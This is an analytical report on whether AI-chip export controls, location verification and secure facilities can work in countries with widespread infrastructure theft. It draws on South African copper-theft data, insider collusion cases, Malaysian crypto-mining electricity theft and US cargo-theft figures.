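# Physical security of AI data centres and chip tracking in countries with widespread infrastructure theft

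## What is to be controlled, and where is it being built?

Compute governance means influencing who can develop or run artificial intelligence (AI) by controlling or monitoring the hardware it needs, mainly AI chips, which are processors built for training or running AI models. The United States restricts where the most powerful of these chips may go, mainly to keep China from getting them, and researchers have proposed further controls, including chips with built-in location verification. Companies have begun to install such chips, or plan to, in countries where thieves routinely strip cables, batteries and transformers from public networks, often with help from insiders, and where customs and police are overstretched. Whether the controls can work there depends on the type of hardware, the ways it can be stolen or diverted, the capability of the host country's government, and the number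 of chips to be monitored.

### From the chip to the data centre

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many calculations at once and were originally designed for computer graphics. The American company Nvidia held about 94% of the market in early 2025, and its American rival AMD held the rest, according to *Take the Train*, a survey of Africa's access to computing power (Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues, 2025).

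Buyers seldom handle a bare chip. Data-centre GPUs usually come eight to a server, a metal box that also contains ordinary processors, memory, fans and network cards and commonly weighs more than 100 kilograms. Servers slide into racks, which are steel cabinets about two metres high, and the data centre is the building that supplies the racks with electricity, cooling and network connections. AI data centres differ from others mainly in how much power each rack uses. A training GPU can draw over 1,200 watts, according to allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026), so eight of them need nearly 10 kilowatts before counting the rest of the server. Data Sciences Corporation's *Oxide Cloud Services bolsters enterprise AI services with Digital Parks Africa* (2026), a company announcement about a site in Centurion, between Johannesburg and Pretoria, gives a figure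 of up to 50 kilowatts for each AI rack, more than ten times the traditional supply. That is enough power for three or perhaps four servers.

Boyd Chislett, an executive of the African technology group Cassava Technologies, estimates that a site with 40,000 GPUs needs over 100 megawatts (Tredger, 2026, *Infrastructure fundamental for Africa to realise AI ambitions*). That works out at 2.5 kilowatts a chip, about twice what the chip itself draws. The rest covers the other server components, the network, cooling and some headroom. When an announcement gives only a site's power, readers can estimate roughly 400 chips per megawatt.

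Prices are less certain because Nvidia publishes no list price for these products. Its H100, the leading chip of 2023, sold for roughly $25,000 to $40,000 in its first years, and newer models cost more. New Zimbabwe's *Masiyiwa’s Cassava taps Silicon Valley’s Graphiant to secure African networks* (2026) puts Cassava's plan for 12,000 GPUs at $720 million, or $60,000 per chip, including whatever else the expansion includes. At that rate, an eight-chip server represents $480,000 of investment.

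Renting chips is expensive too, especially in Africa. In May 2026 an hour on an H100 cost about $13.55 there, compared with a global average of $7.32, according to comments in allAfrica by Sarah Rees, whose company Signwl tracks cloud prices. Rees blamed scarce supply and costly energy. At the African rate, a chip rented out around the clock would bring in almost $119,000 a year, though no provider keeps its chips rented all the time. A missing chip could therefore be valuable without leaving the continent, to anyone with the power and cooling to run it.

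### Why governments reach for the hardware

AI development needs data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are hard to control because anyone can easily copy them and nobody can recall the copies. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, draws on work by Sastry and colleagues to make the case for concentrating on hardware, which is that computing power is observable and measurable, and governments can restrict it because it is physical. A chip is in one place at a time, and training a large model takes hundreds or thousands of chips in buildings that consume megawatts. The supply chain is also very narrow: Nvidia leads in design, the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates manufacture, and only one firm, the Dutch company ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. A regulator could also place legal checks at the data centre, where customers'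 algorithms and data arrive.

The argument that this hardware can be counted is sound as far as it goes, but that doesn't mean anyone has counted it. Lehdonvirta and colleagues tried, using the websites and customer interfaces of six large American and Chinese cloud companies as of October 2023. They recorded which types of GPU each company offered in which country, but could not find out how many. The companies treat the quantities as highly confidential, and none of the ten experts the researchers interviewed would or could supply a figure. The census also left out private clusters, where one interviewee expected any smuggled chips in China to be.

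Their other point concerns jurisdiction, and it is why weak states matter to this subject. A state can impose rules more easily on machines in its own territory than on machines abroad, where its orders are hard to enforce and other governments may contest them. Washington can decide whether a server leaves the factory, but only the host country, where the data centre stands, can send police into the building. Even so, having the machines does not by itself give a government much say over them. *Financing Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Hung, Adan and colleagues, 2026) examines 46 publicly announced African projects and concludes that control stays with a small number of global technology firms, even though 73% of the money goes into capital and physical infrastructure. It calls the presence of infrastructure "necessary but insufficient" for governance capacity. A host government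 may thus have the legal power to inspect a site but lack both the technical knowledge and the bargaining position to use it.

### Licences, location checks and locked buildings

Export licensing is the oldest of the three mechanisms under test. A government bars sellers from shipping certain goods abroad without a licence, and attaches conditions to any licence it grants. The main agency for AI chips is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department. US rules cover Nvidia's chips even when a Taiwanese factory makes them. Officials review the buyer, destination and stated use before shipment. Afterwards they can make an end-use check, a visit to confirm that the goods are where, and with whom, the licence says. Most of the work is therefore paperwork done before shipment, while end-use checks require staff in the country and the host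 government's permission.

Location verification is any method of confirming where a chip is after its sale. In the version that researchers discuss most, a trusted server at a known place sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a fast reply shows that the chip is not far away. This is useful for a country with few inspectors because nobody has to visit the site. But someone still has to act when a chip fails the test, and a chip in its proper rack will pass regardless of who is using it.

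The last mechanism is the secure facility, with fences, guards, cameras, locked cages, vetted staff, and an inventory regularly checked against the machines. Data-centre operators sell reliability, so they have their own reasons to pay for most of this, and it depends less on the state than licensing does. It does depend on the people inside, because walls that keep out strangers do very little to stop an owner who wants to remove the hardware.

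### Three different losses

People who say that chips have "leaked" may mean any of three things, and the remedies have little in common.

Theft means taking hardware against its owner's will. Suppose a night guard at a warehouse near an airport switches off a camera, a crew loads a pallet of servers onto a lorry, and a broker sells them on. The owner has lost several million dollars' worth of equipment. The owner, insurer, manufacturer and exporting government all want the servers recovered, and the police will at least receive a report.

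Diversion means sending chips to a place, user or use that the export rules forbid, usually with the nominal owner's consent. For example, a trading company might order servers for a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, take delivery, and ship them to a buyer in China under a false description. Because the company that signed the papers is the smuggler, nobody involved has any reason to call the police. The company would also readily show an inspector a photograph of the racks to suggest that the servers were still there.

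In the remaining case, the chips do not move. A developer barred from buying chips opens an account with a cloud provider, perhaps through a newly registered firm in a third country, and trains its model over the network. This is remote access, the use of chips without possessing them, and it is the ordinary business of every cloud company. The chips are under guard in the right building, and a location check would confirm it. The problem is the customer's identity, which the provider may not know and may prefer not to ask about. Such an arrangement may be legal, since rules written for shipments do not automatically cover rented computing time.

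Theft, diversion and cloud access by banned customers can all involve insider collusion, meaning help from employees, guards, contractors or officials, but the insiders differ. A thief needs a guard or a driver. A diverter is often already a company director and may need a customs officer, while a banned cloud customer needs only sales staff who don't ask questions. One category can also lead to another over time, as when a thief's broker finds that a banned buyer offers the best price. Diversion may be a serious problem in an orderly trading hub and no particular problem in a country with widespread copper theft.

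### How weak is a weak state?

State capacity is a government's practical ability to enforce its laws, police its territory and keep its officials honest. The usual indirect measure is the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators, which combine surveys of households and firms with expert assessments into six scores, including rule of law, government effectiveness and control of corruption. Each score runs from about −2.5 to +2.5, with the world average near zero. On control of corruption in 2023, Malaysia scored roughly +0.3 and was the only country considered here above the world average. South Africa, Morocco and Indonesia scored between about −0.3 and −0.5, Kenya and Egypt near −0.7, and Nigeria about −1.1. The Bank publishes margins of error with the scores, so small differences between countries are not meaningful.

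The Global Organized Crime Index is more relevant to theft. Its publisher, the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research organisation in Geneva, asks experts to rate 193 countries from 1 to 10 for criminality, where 10 is worst, and separately for resilience, the ability of institutions to resist organised crime. In the 2023 edition, Nigeria scored about 7.3 for criminality, South Africa 7.2, Kenya 7.0 and Indonesia 6.9, all well above the world average of about 5. Malaysia scored a little over 6, while Egypt and Morocco were much nearer the average. Nigeria and South Africa also scored above average for resilience. "Weak state" is a crude description of either country, because both have courts, investigators and a press that pursue their extensive organised crime, with uneven success.

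These numbers have serious gaps for anyone deciding where chips can safely go. They are national averages of opinion, but a data centre depends on one police station, one customs post and one substation. South Africa has several times as many private security guards as police officers, and a well-funded site there buys much of its protection from private firms. The crime index combines drugs, human trafficking, wildlife crime and much else, so a moderate total for Egypt or Morocco is little guide to how their customs officers would treat a mislabelled crate of servers. Neither index covers export-control enforcement, so a good score can mislead. Malaysia has the best corruption score of the seven countries, but it is also the one that has most worried American officials as a transit point for AI chips, because so many pass through it. The countries would probably rank quite differently for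 theft than for diversion.

### What exists, and what has only been announced

Three years ago, these countries had very little AI hardware to guard. In the October 2023 census by Lehdonvirta and colleagues, Nigeria, Kenya, Egypt and Morocco had no cloud regions from any of the six large providers. South Africa and Malaysia each had one region with GPUs, and Indonesia had two. None of those four regions offered a GPU newer than the V100, which dates from 2017.

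The largest documented AI site in the African countries on the list is now Cassava's in Cape Town. Bannier (2026), in *Cassava maps path to 40,000 GPUs*, reported from a conference there in November 2026 that the site has more than 2,000 GPUs. Popa (2026), in *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI*, summarised a Bloomberg report that it is full. In 2025, Cassava's founder, the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa, set out plans for 12,000 Nvidia GPUs at five facilities, in South Africa, Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. The company has also proposed using space it has in Johannesburg for a 20-megawatt installation, enough for about 8,000 chips by Chislett's ratio. Its South African chief executive, Ziaad Suleman, told Bannier that it aspires to reach 40,000 GPUs by 2030.

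Cassava has not yet raised the money. It is talking to investors in the United States and the Middle East about raising up to $1 billion, mostly for GPUs, but Popa noted that the talks may not lead to a deal. At $60,000 a chip, that sum would more than cover the difference of roughly 10,000 chips between the number in Cape Town and the 12,000.

A second South African deployment is smaller and uses newer hardware. The cloud provider Stratos Lab and its partners announced in August 2026 that they would install more than 50 servers with over 400 of Nvidia's B300 chips. *Nvidia's top AI chips are coming to a Centurion data centre* (van Rooyen, 2026) places the servers at Digital Parks Africa's Samrand campus. According to *Local AI cloud project puts over 400 Nvidia GPUs to work* (Moyo, 2026), the companies did not disclose the deal's value or when the machines will start work, so the project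 counts as committed but not yet operating.

The work at Centurion is split among four companies, which matters for anyone writing a licence condition. Giga Computing, a Taiwanese manufacturer, supplies the servers; Ecoblox procures and installs them; Digital Parks Africa provides the building and the power; and Stratos Lab rents out the computing capacity, including as "bare metal", where the customer gets a whole machine. An inspector who found an empty slot in a rack would have four companies to ask, and at most one of them would know who the final user was.

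On 8 September 2026, Vodafone Business, Cassava and the Egyptian engineering group Elsewedy Electric agreed to build what they call Egypt's first sovereign AI data centre, meaning one that keeps data and computing under national jurisdiction. *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy sign $1bn deal for Egypt AI data centre* (Williams, 2026) reports that the site will have an initial capacity of 20 megawatts, and that Vodafone will bring cloud services and customers, Cassava will operate the site and deal with Nvidia, and Elsewedy will build it and supply the power. Vodacom's Egyptian unit will invest through the joint venture, according to TechCentral's *Egypt's biggest data centre will have Vodacom money behind it* (2026). Cassava's press release is titled *Launch of Egypt’s First National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Factory*, but the event was a signing ceremony.

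Morocco's project is by far the largest planned. *NVIDIA Confirms Morocco in Two African AI Compute Projects* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a 500-megawatt "Nexus AI Factory" near Casablanca that has a site, an initial budget and Nvidia's confirmation. If fully built, it could power about 200,000 chips, a hundred times the number in Cape Town. The mobile operator MTN plans an AI-ready site in Nigeria with an investor from the United Arab Emirates, and another in South Africa.

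Kenya is the reason to treat such plans with caution. In 2024 Microsoft and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, announced a data centre of more than $1 billion at Olkaria, to run on geothermal power, starting at 100 megawatts and growing to a gigawatt. By June 2026 allAfrica reported that the project "did not proceed". In August Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* called it suspended, and in September *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (Whitehead, 2026) described it as Microsoft's most stalled African project. These accounts differ, but the data centre is not operating. Sandy Okoth, who directs the Investment Deal Room at the state agency Invest Kenya, told a conference that the project would have taken more than half the country's power. Okoth's own figures show that this is an exaggeration, since a gigawatt is a third of Kenya's 3,000 megawatts of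 generation and about two-fifths of its peak demand, but either share would be extraordinary for one customer. The main obstacle, according to Okoth, was that G42 reportedly wanted state guarantees for the full expansion, which would have left taxpayers carrying a private investor's risk. *Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that a Greek company, Amaco Energy Group, has since proposed a $1.5 billion AI data centre in Mombasa that would not use the national grid.

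More of these schemes may end up like Olkaria. *Data centre investments are a gamble for Africa*, from ISS African Futures at the Institute for Security Studies in South Africa, cited a 42% fall in foreign direct investment in Africa in the first half of 2025 and waning foreign interest in paying for grids. It also noted that servers and chips need replacing every few years, on average. Any site that survives will therefore regularly retire thousands of used but still valuable processors, and whoever tracked their arrival will also have to track their removal.

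### A small share of a large build-out

All this is very little by world standards. Africa Confidential put the continent's share of global data-centre capacity at 0.6%, and allAfrica cited an industry estimate of 30 megawatts for the live load of all East African data centres in 2025, including those not used for AI. Single companies such as Meta hold tens or hundreds of thousands of advanced GPUs. The loss of every chip in Cape Town would not noticeably change the global balance of computing power.

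Small deployments are easier to inspect, though. Two thousand GPUs, at eight to a server, fill about 250 servers, and two people with a list of serial numbers could check them in a day or so. Controls that would be hopeless for a million chips scattered over a continent are feasible for a few thousand in a handful of known buildings, even where the state has little capacity to spare. The difficulty would arise if Casablanca or a similar project were built at full size before anyone had set up inspections.

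Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, had several hundred megawatts of data centres running by 2025, more than ten times the East African total, and developers had plans for several thousand more. Indonesia is building on Batam, an island on the other side of Singapore. Chip volumes in the two countries are already large enough for a missing consignment to go unnoticed and for a rented cluster to train a serious model. Diversion and remote access therefore matter most there today, while the African sites are a test of whether controls can be in place before chips arrive in bulk.

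## What is stolen where infrastructure theft is endemic, and who helps?

South Africa already hosts the 2,000 GPUs in Cape Town, and it has better records of infrastructure theft than the other host countries. Thieves there mostly take copper cable, but also batteries, generators, diesel, transformers and steel from pylons. A data centre depends on much of the same equipment. The thieves also have about twenty years of practice at getting heavy goods past guards and selling them.

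### Telecoms: a tripling that may be a rise of a fifth

The Independent Communications Authority of South Africa (ICASA), the telecoms regulator, asks operators each year what theft and vandalism cost them. According to ICASA's *The State of the ICT Sector Report of South Africa* (2026), the cost of theft rose by 189%, from R69.6 million in 2024 to R201.5 million in 2025 (about $11 million at the 2024 average of R18.33 to the dollar). The cost of vandalism fell by 34% over the same period, from R213.8 million to R140.9 million.

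Theft and vandalism together came to R283.4 million in 2024 and R342.4 million in 2025, an increase of 21%. Theft rose by R131.9 million while vandalism fell by R72.9 million. If the whole fall came from operators moving incidents from one heading to the other, relabelling would explain 55% of the rise in theft, and the remaining R59 million would be a real increase. Relabelling could explain a larger share if vandalism was actually getting worse. Some relabelling is likely, because one break-in usually involves both. When a crew smashes a tower's equipment cabinet and takes the batteries, the operator has to choose which heading to record the cost under. ICASA offers only tentative explanations, such as more cable theft and a stronger resale market for the rise in theft, and better surveillance for the fall in vandalism.

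The operators also report these numbers themselves, which ICASA lists as a limitation. According to a footnote on internet revenue in ICASA's *The State of the ICT Sector Report of South Africa* (2025), one licensee supplied no data in 2023 but did in 2024. A similar gap could distort the theft costs just as easily. With only two years to compare, the data support no stronger claim than that the combined cost rose by about a fifth.

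Some of the larger figures in circulation are plainly wrong. *Protecting Africa's critical national infrastructure* (African Wireless Communications, 2024) puts the losses of Telkom, the former telephone monopoly, at R7 billion a year, twenty times what ICASA found for the whole sector. The figure probably comes from *South Africa's illicit copper economy* (Irish-Qhobosheane, 2023), a study for the Global Initiative, which publishes the crime index. In that study, R7 billion is the combined direct loss in 2021 of Telkom, the power utility Eskom, the freight railway Transnet and the passenger railway Prasa.

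### Rail, power and the R45 billion

Transnet lost 1,121 kilometres of cable in its financial year to March 2023, about three kilometres a day. That was down from 1,506 kilometres the year before, but up from 120 five years earlier. The average length taken in each theft also grew, from 75 metres to almost 290. Levin, Makgetla and colleagues (2022), in *Measures to prevent theft of scrap metal*, a study for the trade department, traced virtually all of the increase up to early 2022 to overhead cable. This cable is thick, carries high voltage and takes skill and machinery to remove, so the growth came from organised crews.

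Daily Maverick (2025) reported that Transnet's security incidents of all kinds fell by 23% in 2024/25, to 6,345, though the company was spending almost R4 billion on security and still lost 4.5 million tonnes of freight to copper theft. Daily Investor reported that revenue losses from security incidents fell by 21% that year, to R1.59 billion.

The figure that officials quote most often is more than R45 billion a year in economic damage from copper theft. Allie, in *Metals theft*, a government article, credits it to Genesis Analytics, a consultancy that the trade department hired. Slides that the department showed to parliament, the Department of Trade, Industry and Competition's *Draft Policy Proposals on Measures to Restrict and Regulate Trade* (2022), set out the sum:

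| Item | R billion a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mines: gross revenue forgone | 30 | Minerals Council, the mining companies' association |
| Electricity networks | 7 | Eskom's estimate for the whole country |
| Prasa: repairs, lost revenue, lost wages, commuters' taxi fares | 4.7 | Partly scaled from two years of costs |
| Transnet: security, repairs, lost revenue | 4.6 | Scaled up from ten months |

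The items add up to R46.3 billion, which the department rounded to "more than R46.5 billion". In November 2022, the South African Government's *Trade and Industry on measures to restrict scrap metal trade* gave the total as R47 billion.

Nearly two-thirds of this total is the mines' forgone revenue, which is the least reliable entry. Levin and colleagues describe the R30 billion as the cost of all lost or delayed mining shipments, but Transnet had other problems besides theft. Irish-Qhobosheane cites a later Minerals Council estimate, also R30 billion, for coal exports lost in 2022/23. The council attributed only about 20% of that loss to cable theft and power disruptions. Applying that share to the table would cut the mines' entry to R6 billion and the total to about R22 billion. The entry is also gross revenue, with no deduction for the cost of mining the coal.

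Other estimates run from a small fraction of this to several times as much. Levin and colleagues put the stolen metal at around R2 billion in 2020 and the repairs and interruptions at closer to R10 billion. Evert Swanepoel of the Copper Development Association Africa told ProtectionWeb that the damage was at least R8 billion a year. At the other extreme, the four companies' 2021 figures included R187 billion of losses to the wider economy. Eskom's numbers are especially hard to reconcile. It told Reuters that copper theft cost it R5 billion to R7 billion a year (*Exclusive-How the illicit copper trade is sapping South Africa*, 2021). Levin and colleagues received a figure of R2 billion for Eskom alone, and found that Eskom had reported only R100 million of cable theft to the police for 2020/21. These figures exclude stolen electricity, which is a separate crime. *Eskom's R30bn profit can't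 outrun R6bn electricity theft* (Mawson, 2026) put Eskom's losses from theft, meter tampering and a hacked system for selling prepaid power at R6.6 billion.

I would not rely on any of the national totals. The ratio of replacement costs to total losses is much more reliable. Replacing stolen material made up only about a tenth of what cable theft cost Transnet, and most of the rest was lost business and spending on security. A data-centre owner whose feeder cable is stolen would likewise face a modest bill for copper and a very large one for idle machines.

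### How stolen copper becomes clean copper

Irish-Qhobosheane's account of the trade, which draws on interviews with police, dealers and investigators, describes crews that scout a line or depot in advance and post lookouts while they work. Gangs in Alexandra, a crowded township in Johannesburg, also rely on officials, guards and contractors to tell them where copper is poorly protected.

Two kinds of thieves do the cutting. Petty thieves, many of them supporting a drug habit, take small amounts from municipal networks with hand tools. Organised crews of ten to thirty people bring trucks, winches and often guns. One syndicate disguised itself as a road-maintenance crew, with yellow warning lights on hired vehicles and reflective jackets for its men.

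The crew then takes the cable somewhere quiet, strips or burns off the insulation and sells the metal, often to a "bucket shop", a small unregistered scrap dealer who pays cash. In 2023 the crew usually got R15 to R20 a kilogram. The dealer, or a larger recycler further up the supply chain, shreds the copper or melts it into ingots, after which its origin is practically impossible to prove. Processed copper sold for R140 to R160 a kilogram that year. Irish-Qhobosheane found at least five large registered recyclers that consistently take stolen metal and mix it with their legal stock.

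The last step is export, mainly through the ports of Durban and Cape Town, in containers with false papers. In 2022 a Durban court convicted a Cape Town exporter whose consignment of scrap metal was described as "polymers and ethylene". Exporters also pass off scrap as newly mined copper. They declared more than 100,000 tonnes of raw copper a year between 2017 and 2021, but the mines reported exporting only 25,000 tonnes in 2019. Levin and colleagues conclude that most of the difference is mislabelled smelted scrap. Some of this scrap is legally obtained, because it too earns more abroad if exporters evade the rule that they must first offer it to local buyers at a discount.

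The people who take the physical risk earn the least. In April 2023 a court in George convicted Malome Matsetela, a Johannesburg scrap dealer, and four men who stole for him. In about two years he had received more than R15 million for copper through 241 sales to one of the country's largest recyclers, which says it does not knowingly buy stolen metal. The four thieves had made between R119,480 and R506,114 each. Matsetela's effective sentence was 18 years. In a much smaller case, a court in Gqeberha gave a man five years, two of them suspended, for possessing 25 metres of Telkom cable. The National Prosecuting Authority's *Foreign national imprisoned for possession of stolen essential infrastructure* (2025) valued the cable at R520, though a bucket shop would have paid perhaps R150 for it.

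In January 2022, Kenya's government banned all trade in scrap metal to close the market for stolen equipment, after Kenya Power had lost 1,950 transformers and other equipment in a year. Only 20 of the 700 dealers the government knew about had a licence when the ban began. Black-market prices fell to about a fifth of their earlier level, which should discourage thieves, but dealers stockpiled metal or drove it over the border to Tanzania. The government lifted the ban from May, and nobody has properly evaluated the ban's effect on theft.

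Stolen batteries and generators take a shorter route than copper because nobody needs to melt them. In a country with unreliable power, many shops and households want a working machine. The serial number stays on the case, but these buyers have no reason to look it up. An AI server is also sold to be used, since it is worth almost nothing as scrap. The thief has to find someone able to run it, and a bucket shop can't help with that. But a server thief could use the forwarding and customs agents at the export end of the copper trade, who are willing to pass a container under a false description.

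### Why theft rises when the power goes off

South Africa's power cuts came mostly from "load shedding", in which Eskom switched off areas in turn because it could not generate enough electricity. Daily Investor's *Vodacom's R100 million a year crime battle* relays the mobile operator MTN's account that vandalism and the theft of batteries and generators rose sharply at its base stations during the longest cuts. The companies that own the towers recorded a 250% increase in lost generators. Taken literally, that is three and a half times as many as before, but MTN gave no counts, so the rise could be from 20 to 70 or from 200 to 700.

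Power outages may encourage theft in several ways. Thieves can safely cut a cable that carries no current. Streetlights are out, and electric fences, cameras and alarms fail if the outage outlasts their batteries. Outages are also why sites have generators to steal and why people nearby want to buy them.

Figures from Johannesburg allow a rough estimate of how much power cuts affect cable theft. The Outlier (2024) counted an average of six cable thefts a day in the city in the year to June 2023, up from four a day six years earlier. Load shedding was almost absent in the earlier year and very heavy in the later one, yet cable thefts rose by half, far less than thefts of MTN's generators. The worst month was July 2022, which had 273 incidents and began with some of the deepest power cuts the country had seen until then.

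But theft has not fallen along with load shedding. ICASA's higher theft figure is for the year to September 2025, when national cuts were rare. Nomvuyiso Batyi, who heads the operators' lobby group, told TechCentral in April 2026 that local outages remain widespread and that "wherever there are power outages vandalism also increases". Her members want relief on diesel costs and service targets, so she has an interest in drawing that link. Cable theft is also a common cause of outages. I take the MTN figure as good evidence that long cuts leave lightly guarded sites exposed, but weak evidence about a site with staff on duty and generators that start within seconds.

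### Who opens the gate

Most of the documented insider cases come from fenced, guarded sites. In February 2021 the Hawks, the police unit for serious crime, arrested four Transnet employees at a depot in Koedoespoort, Pretoria, over copper worth about R1.9 million, and two scrap dealers later turned themselves in. Levin and colleagues describe what is probably the same case, with a different date, and add that the employees were selling to a local scrapyard. In eThekwini, the municipality that includes Durban, police recovered municipal cable worth R6 million in 2020 and another R4 million in March 2021, and linked both hauls to one syndicate. The syndicate had been taking up to 20 rolls a day from the municipality's depots, and police believed it had high-level inside connections.

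In separate incidents in 2022, police arrested Eskom security personnel in Mpumalanga and the Free State for stealing copper cable, which they had been selling to local scrapyards. The Mpumalanga investigation began after an attack on a major transmission line cut off power to thousands of people. The previous October, three guards in Vereeniging, south of Johannesburg, had been caught stripping copper from transformers during their night shift. Contractors can also do damage without stealing anything. In November 2022, Eskom announced that a maintenance contractor's employee had admitted draining the oil from a bearing at its Camden power station, apparently to bring his employer more repair work.

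Fewer named cases involve mobile towers. Christopher Greaves, a researcher at the tower-industry firm TowerXchange, told African Wireless Communications that "a lot of theft takes place internally across a very large supply chain". He recommended fewer layers of subcontracting, because an operator may hire a tower company, which hires a maintenance firm, which hires the person who holds the key.

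Insiders help thieves in four ways. The simplest is telling them where valuable stock is and when nobody will be watching it. The second is giving them access. At Chris Hani Baragwanath Hospital in Soweto, thieves removed copper pipes in December 2022 from a locked control room that even the staff could not enter, and nobody could explain how. Third, insiders let security lapse, for example by leaving an alarm off or waving a loaded vehicle through. A doctor at another Johannesburg hospital pointed out that moving stolen pipes and cables takes a big vehicle, which has to leave through a guarded gate. Fourth, insiders falsify paperwork, from stock records that hide a missing roll to customs forms that mislabel a container.

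Insiders will help thieves for little money. A construction company told Irish-Qhobosheane that its employees had helped steal copper bars worth R75,000 from a storeroom. The thieves sold the bars for R5,000 to a reputable dealer who regularly supplied the company.

Employees cannot be relied on to report colleagues who steal. In a mid-2010s survey cited by Levin and colleagues, just under half of employees at the electricity utility in Mangaung, the municipality around Bloemfontein, said they would report a colleague for stealing cable. Many expected management to do nothing about it, and half did not consider their employer fair.

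People nevertheless talk about insiders more confidently than the evidence warrants. Most of these cases are arrests with no reported verdict, and the firmest convictions are of outsiders, such as Matsetela and his crew. *Transnet welcomes conviction of infrastructure criminals* (Jardim, 2025) reported that courts had convicted 26 people in one Free State district over R29 million of cable and other equipment, without identifying any of them as employees. When police arrested five people on a private coal railway in Mpumalanga in November 2026, *Five arrested for railway infrastructure theft* (SAnews, 2026) mentioned allegations against security personnel but called them unverified. Depot cases may also be over-represented, since an employee with stolen cable at home is easier to catch than someone who tips off a gang by telephone.

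The best official evidence of collusion is about executives. The judicial commission on "state capture", which Raymond Zondo chaired from 2018 to 2022, found that senior people at Transnet and Eskom had helped steer contracts to politically connected businesses. Because this required no break-in, it is a better model for how AI chips might be diverted than for how they might be stolen.

### Nigerian oil and Malaysian miners

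Nigeria's telecoms operators lost almost ₦27 billion in 2023 to repairs and missed revenue from damaged cables, according to African Wireless Communications. That figure covers all kinds of damage, including the many accidental fibre cuts by road builders. Thieves often target generators because the public electricity supply is so poor. In 2024 the government made it a crime to damage telecoms infrastructure, including data centres, but Michael Ike Enebeli of Galooli, which sells remote monitoring, doubts that the authorities have the will to prosecute.

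Oil theft is the more instructive Nigerian case. In October 2022 Mele Kyari, then head of the state oil company, told a parliamentary committee that investigators had found an illegal four-kilometre pipe that ran from the Forcados export terminal into the sea and had been in use for nine years. Forcados is one of the country's main terminals, with guards, engineers and naval patrols nearby, so someone who worked there very likely knew. Security at an important site evidently can't be relied on to prevent theft if the people who measure what goes in and out are incompetent or complicit.

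In Malaysia, some cryptocurrency miners steal electricity to run hidden computers. These machines earn digital coins by performing huge numbers of calculations, and electricity is their main running cost. The miners connect a cable upstream of the meter so that they pay for almost none of it. The energy ministry told parliament in November 2025 that this had cost Tenaga Nasional, the main power utility, about RM4.6 billion ($1.1 billion) since 2020, at 13,827 premises. Most were shops, houses and warehouses. Police in Miri, on Borneo, crushed 1,069 seized machines with a steamroller in 2021.

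Tenaga finds the sites largely by comparing the power entering a neighbourhood, measured at the local substation, with the power customers are billed for. If the gap is too large, inspectors search the area with hand-held sensors and thermal cameras, sometimes on drones, because computers turn nearly all of their electricity into heat. Neighbours' complaints about the fans also help. The utility keeps a database of the owners and tenants of suspect premises, since miners who lose one site tend to rent another.

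AI servers would show up in the same way, and sooner, because one eight-GPU server draws about as much power as three mining machines. A hundred such servers need over a megawatt. But the subtraction catches only people who steal their electricity. A smuggler with a few million dollars' worth of GPUs can afford to pay the bill, and the consumption would look normal in a factory or a rented corner of a commercial data centre. Thermal cameras can confirm that a building is full of computers but cannot show whose they are. Miners also set up in nearly 14,000 places even though the country has the best corruption score of the seven.

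### How much of this applies to a data centre?

Casual theft is hardly a threat to Cassava's GPUs, which sit in one building. South Africa's rail and power lines cover 500,000 kilometres, according to the trade department's slides, with hundreds of thousands of separate sites, far too many to guard. A thief with bolt cutters can walk up to a railway line at night, but he will not get into a locked server hall, and he would have no buyer for what he found there.

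Equipment and supplies outside the data hall are more exposed. In April 2023 large parts of Tshwane, the municipality that includes Centurion, lost power for several days after vandals weakened three pylons and the lines collapsed. The following year a fire in Johannesburg, which The Outlier attributed to cable theft, left some residents without electricity for a week. A data centre would run on diesel through either outage, but an AI site needs a lot of it. Large generators burn roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so the 20-megawatt installation that Cassava has proposed for Johannesburg would use about 120,000 litres a day, or three big tankers. Greaves notes that much fuel theft happens on the road and at depots, before the diesel reaches a site. Thieves looking for copper also cut fibre, though it has no scrap value, and customers and anyone checking on the chips from abroad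 then lose contact with the machines. The cooling plant, which often stands outside the hall too, contains a lot of copper pipe.

Insider collusion is the feature of infrastructure theft that applies most directly to data centres, because a thief who can't break in needs help from someone inside. Far more money would be at stake than in cable theft. At the 2023 prices that Irish-Qhobosheane gives, processed copper was worth less than $9 a kilogram, while a new AI server, at Cassava's planned spending per chip, costs thousands of dollars a kilogram. Two such servers cost more than Matsetela took in over two years of dealing in stolen copper. The total cost of theft that South Africa's telecoms operators reported for 2025 would buy about 23. Stolen servers would sell for well below list price, but thieves could still offer a guard several years' wages for one night's help.

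When a working server stops, its customer complains and the monitoring software raises an alarm, usually within minutes. A roll of cable lacks that protection. A server still in its crate has no customer, so the closest match to eThekwini's depots is the warehouse where new machines are stored before installation, or old ones before disposal.

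## Are AI chips themselves being stolen?

Thieves do steal AI chips, mostly while the machines are still in crates. The best records come from the United States, which has stronger policing than most of the host countries but still lost a lot of data-centre equipment in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* cites NBC's figure of more than $100 million in losses since June and mentions one $38 million theft in Reno, Nevada.

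The longest-running count comes from CargoNet, part of the data company Verisk, which collects reports of cargo theft in the United States and Canada. The annual figures are from Verisk (2026), and the 2026 figures are from Claims Journal's *Verisk* (2026). The 2024 loss is calculated from the 60% rise that Verisk reported for 2025.

| Period | Incidents | Estimated losses | Average value of a theft |
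|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3,607 | about $453 million | $202,364 |
| 2025 | 3,594 | nearly $725 million | $273,990 |
| January to September 2026 | 2,072 | $718.9 million | $448,456 |

Thieves are stealing fewer loads but targeting more valuable ones. Nineteen thefts in the third quarter of 2026 were worth $1 million or more, up from nine a year earlier, and many of them involved electronics or data-centre materials. But copper thefts are still more common, even in the country with the most AI hardware to steal. CargoNet recorded 34 of them in that quarter, compared with 20 thefts of computers and accessories.

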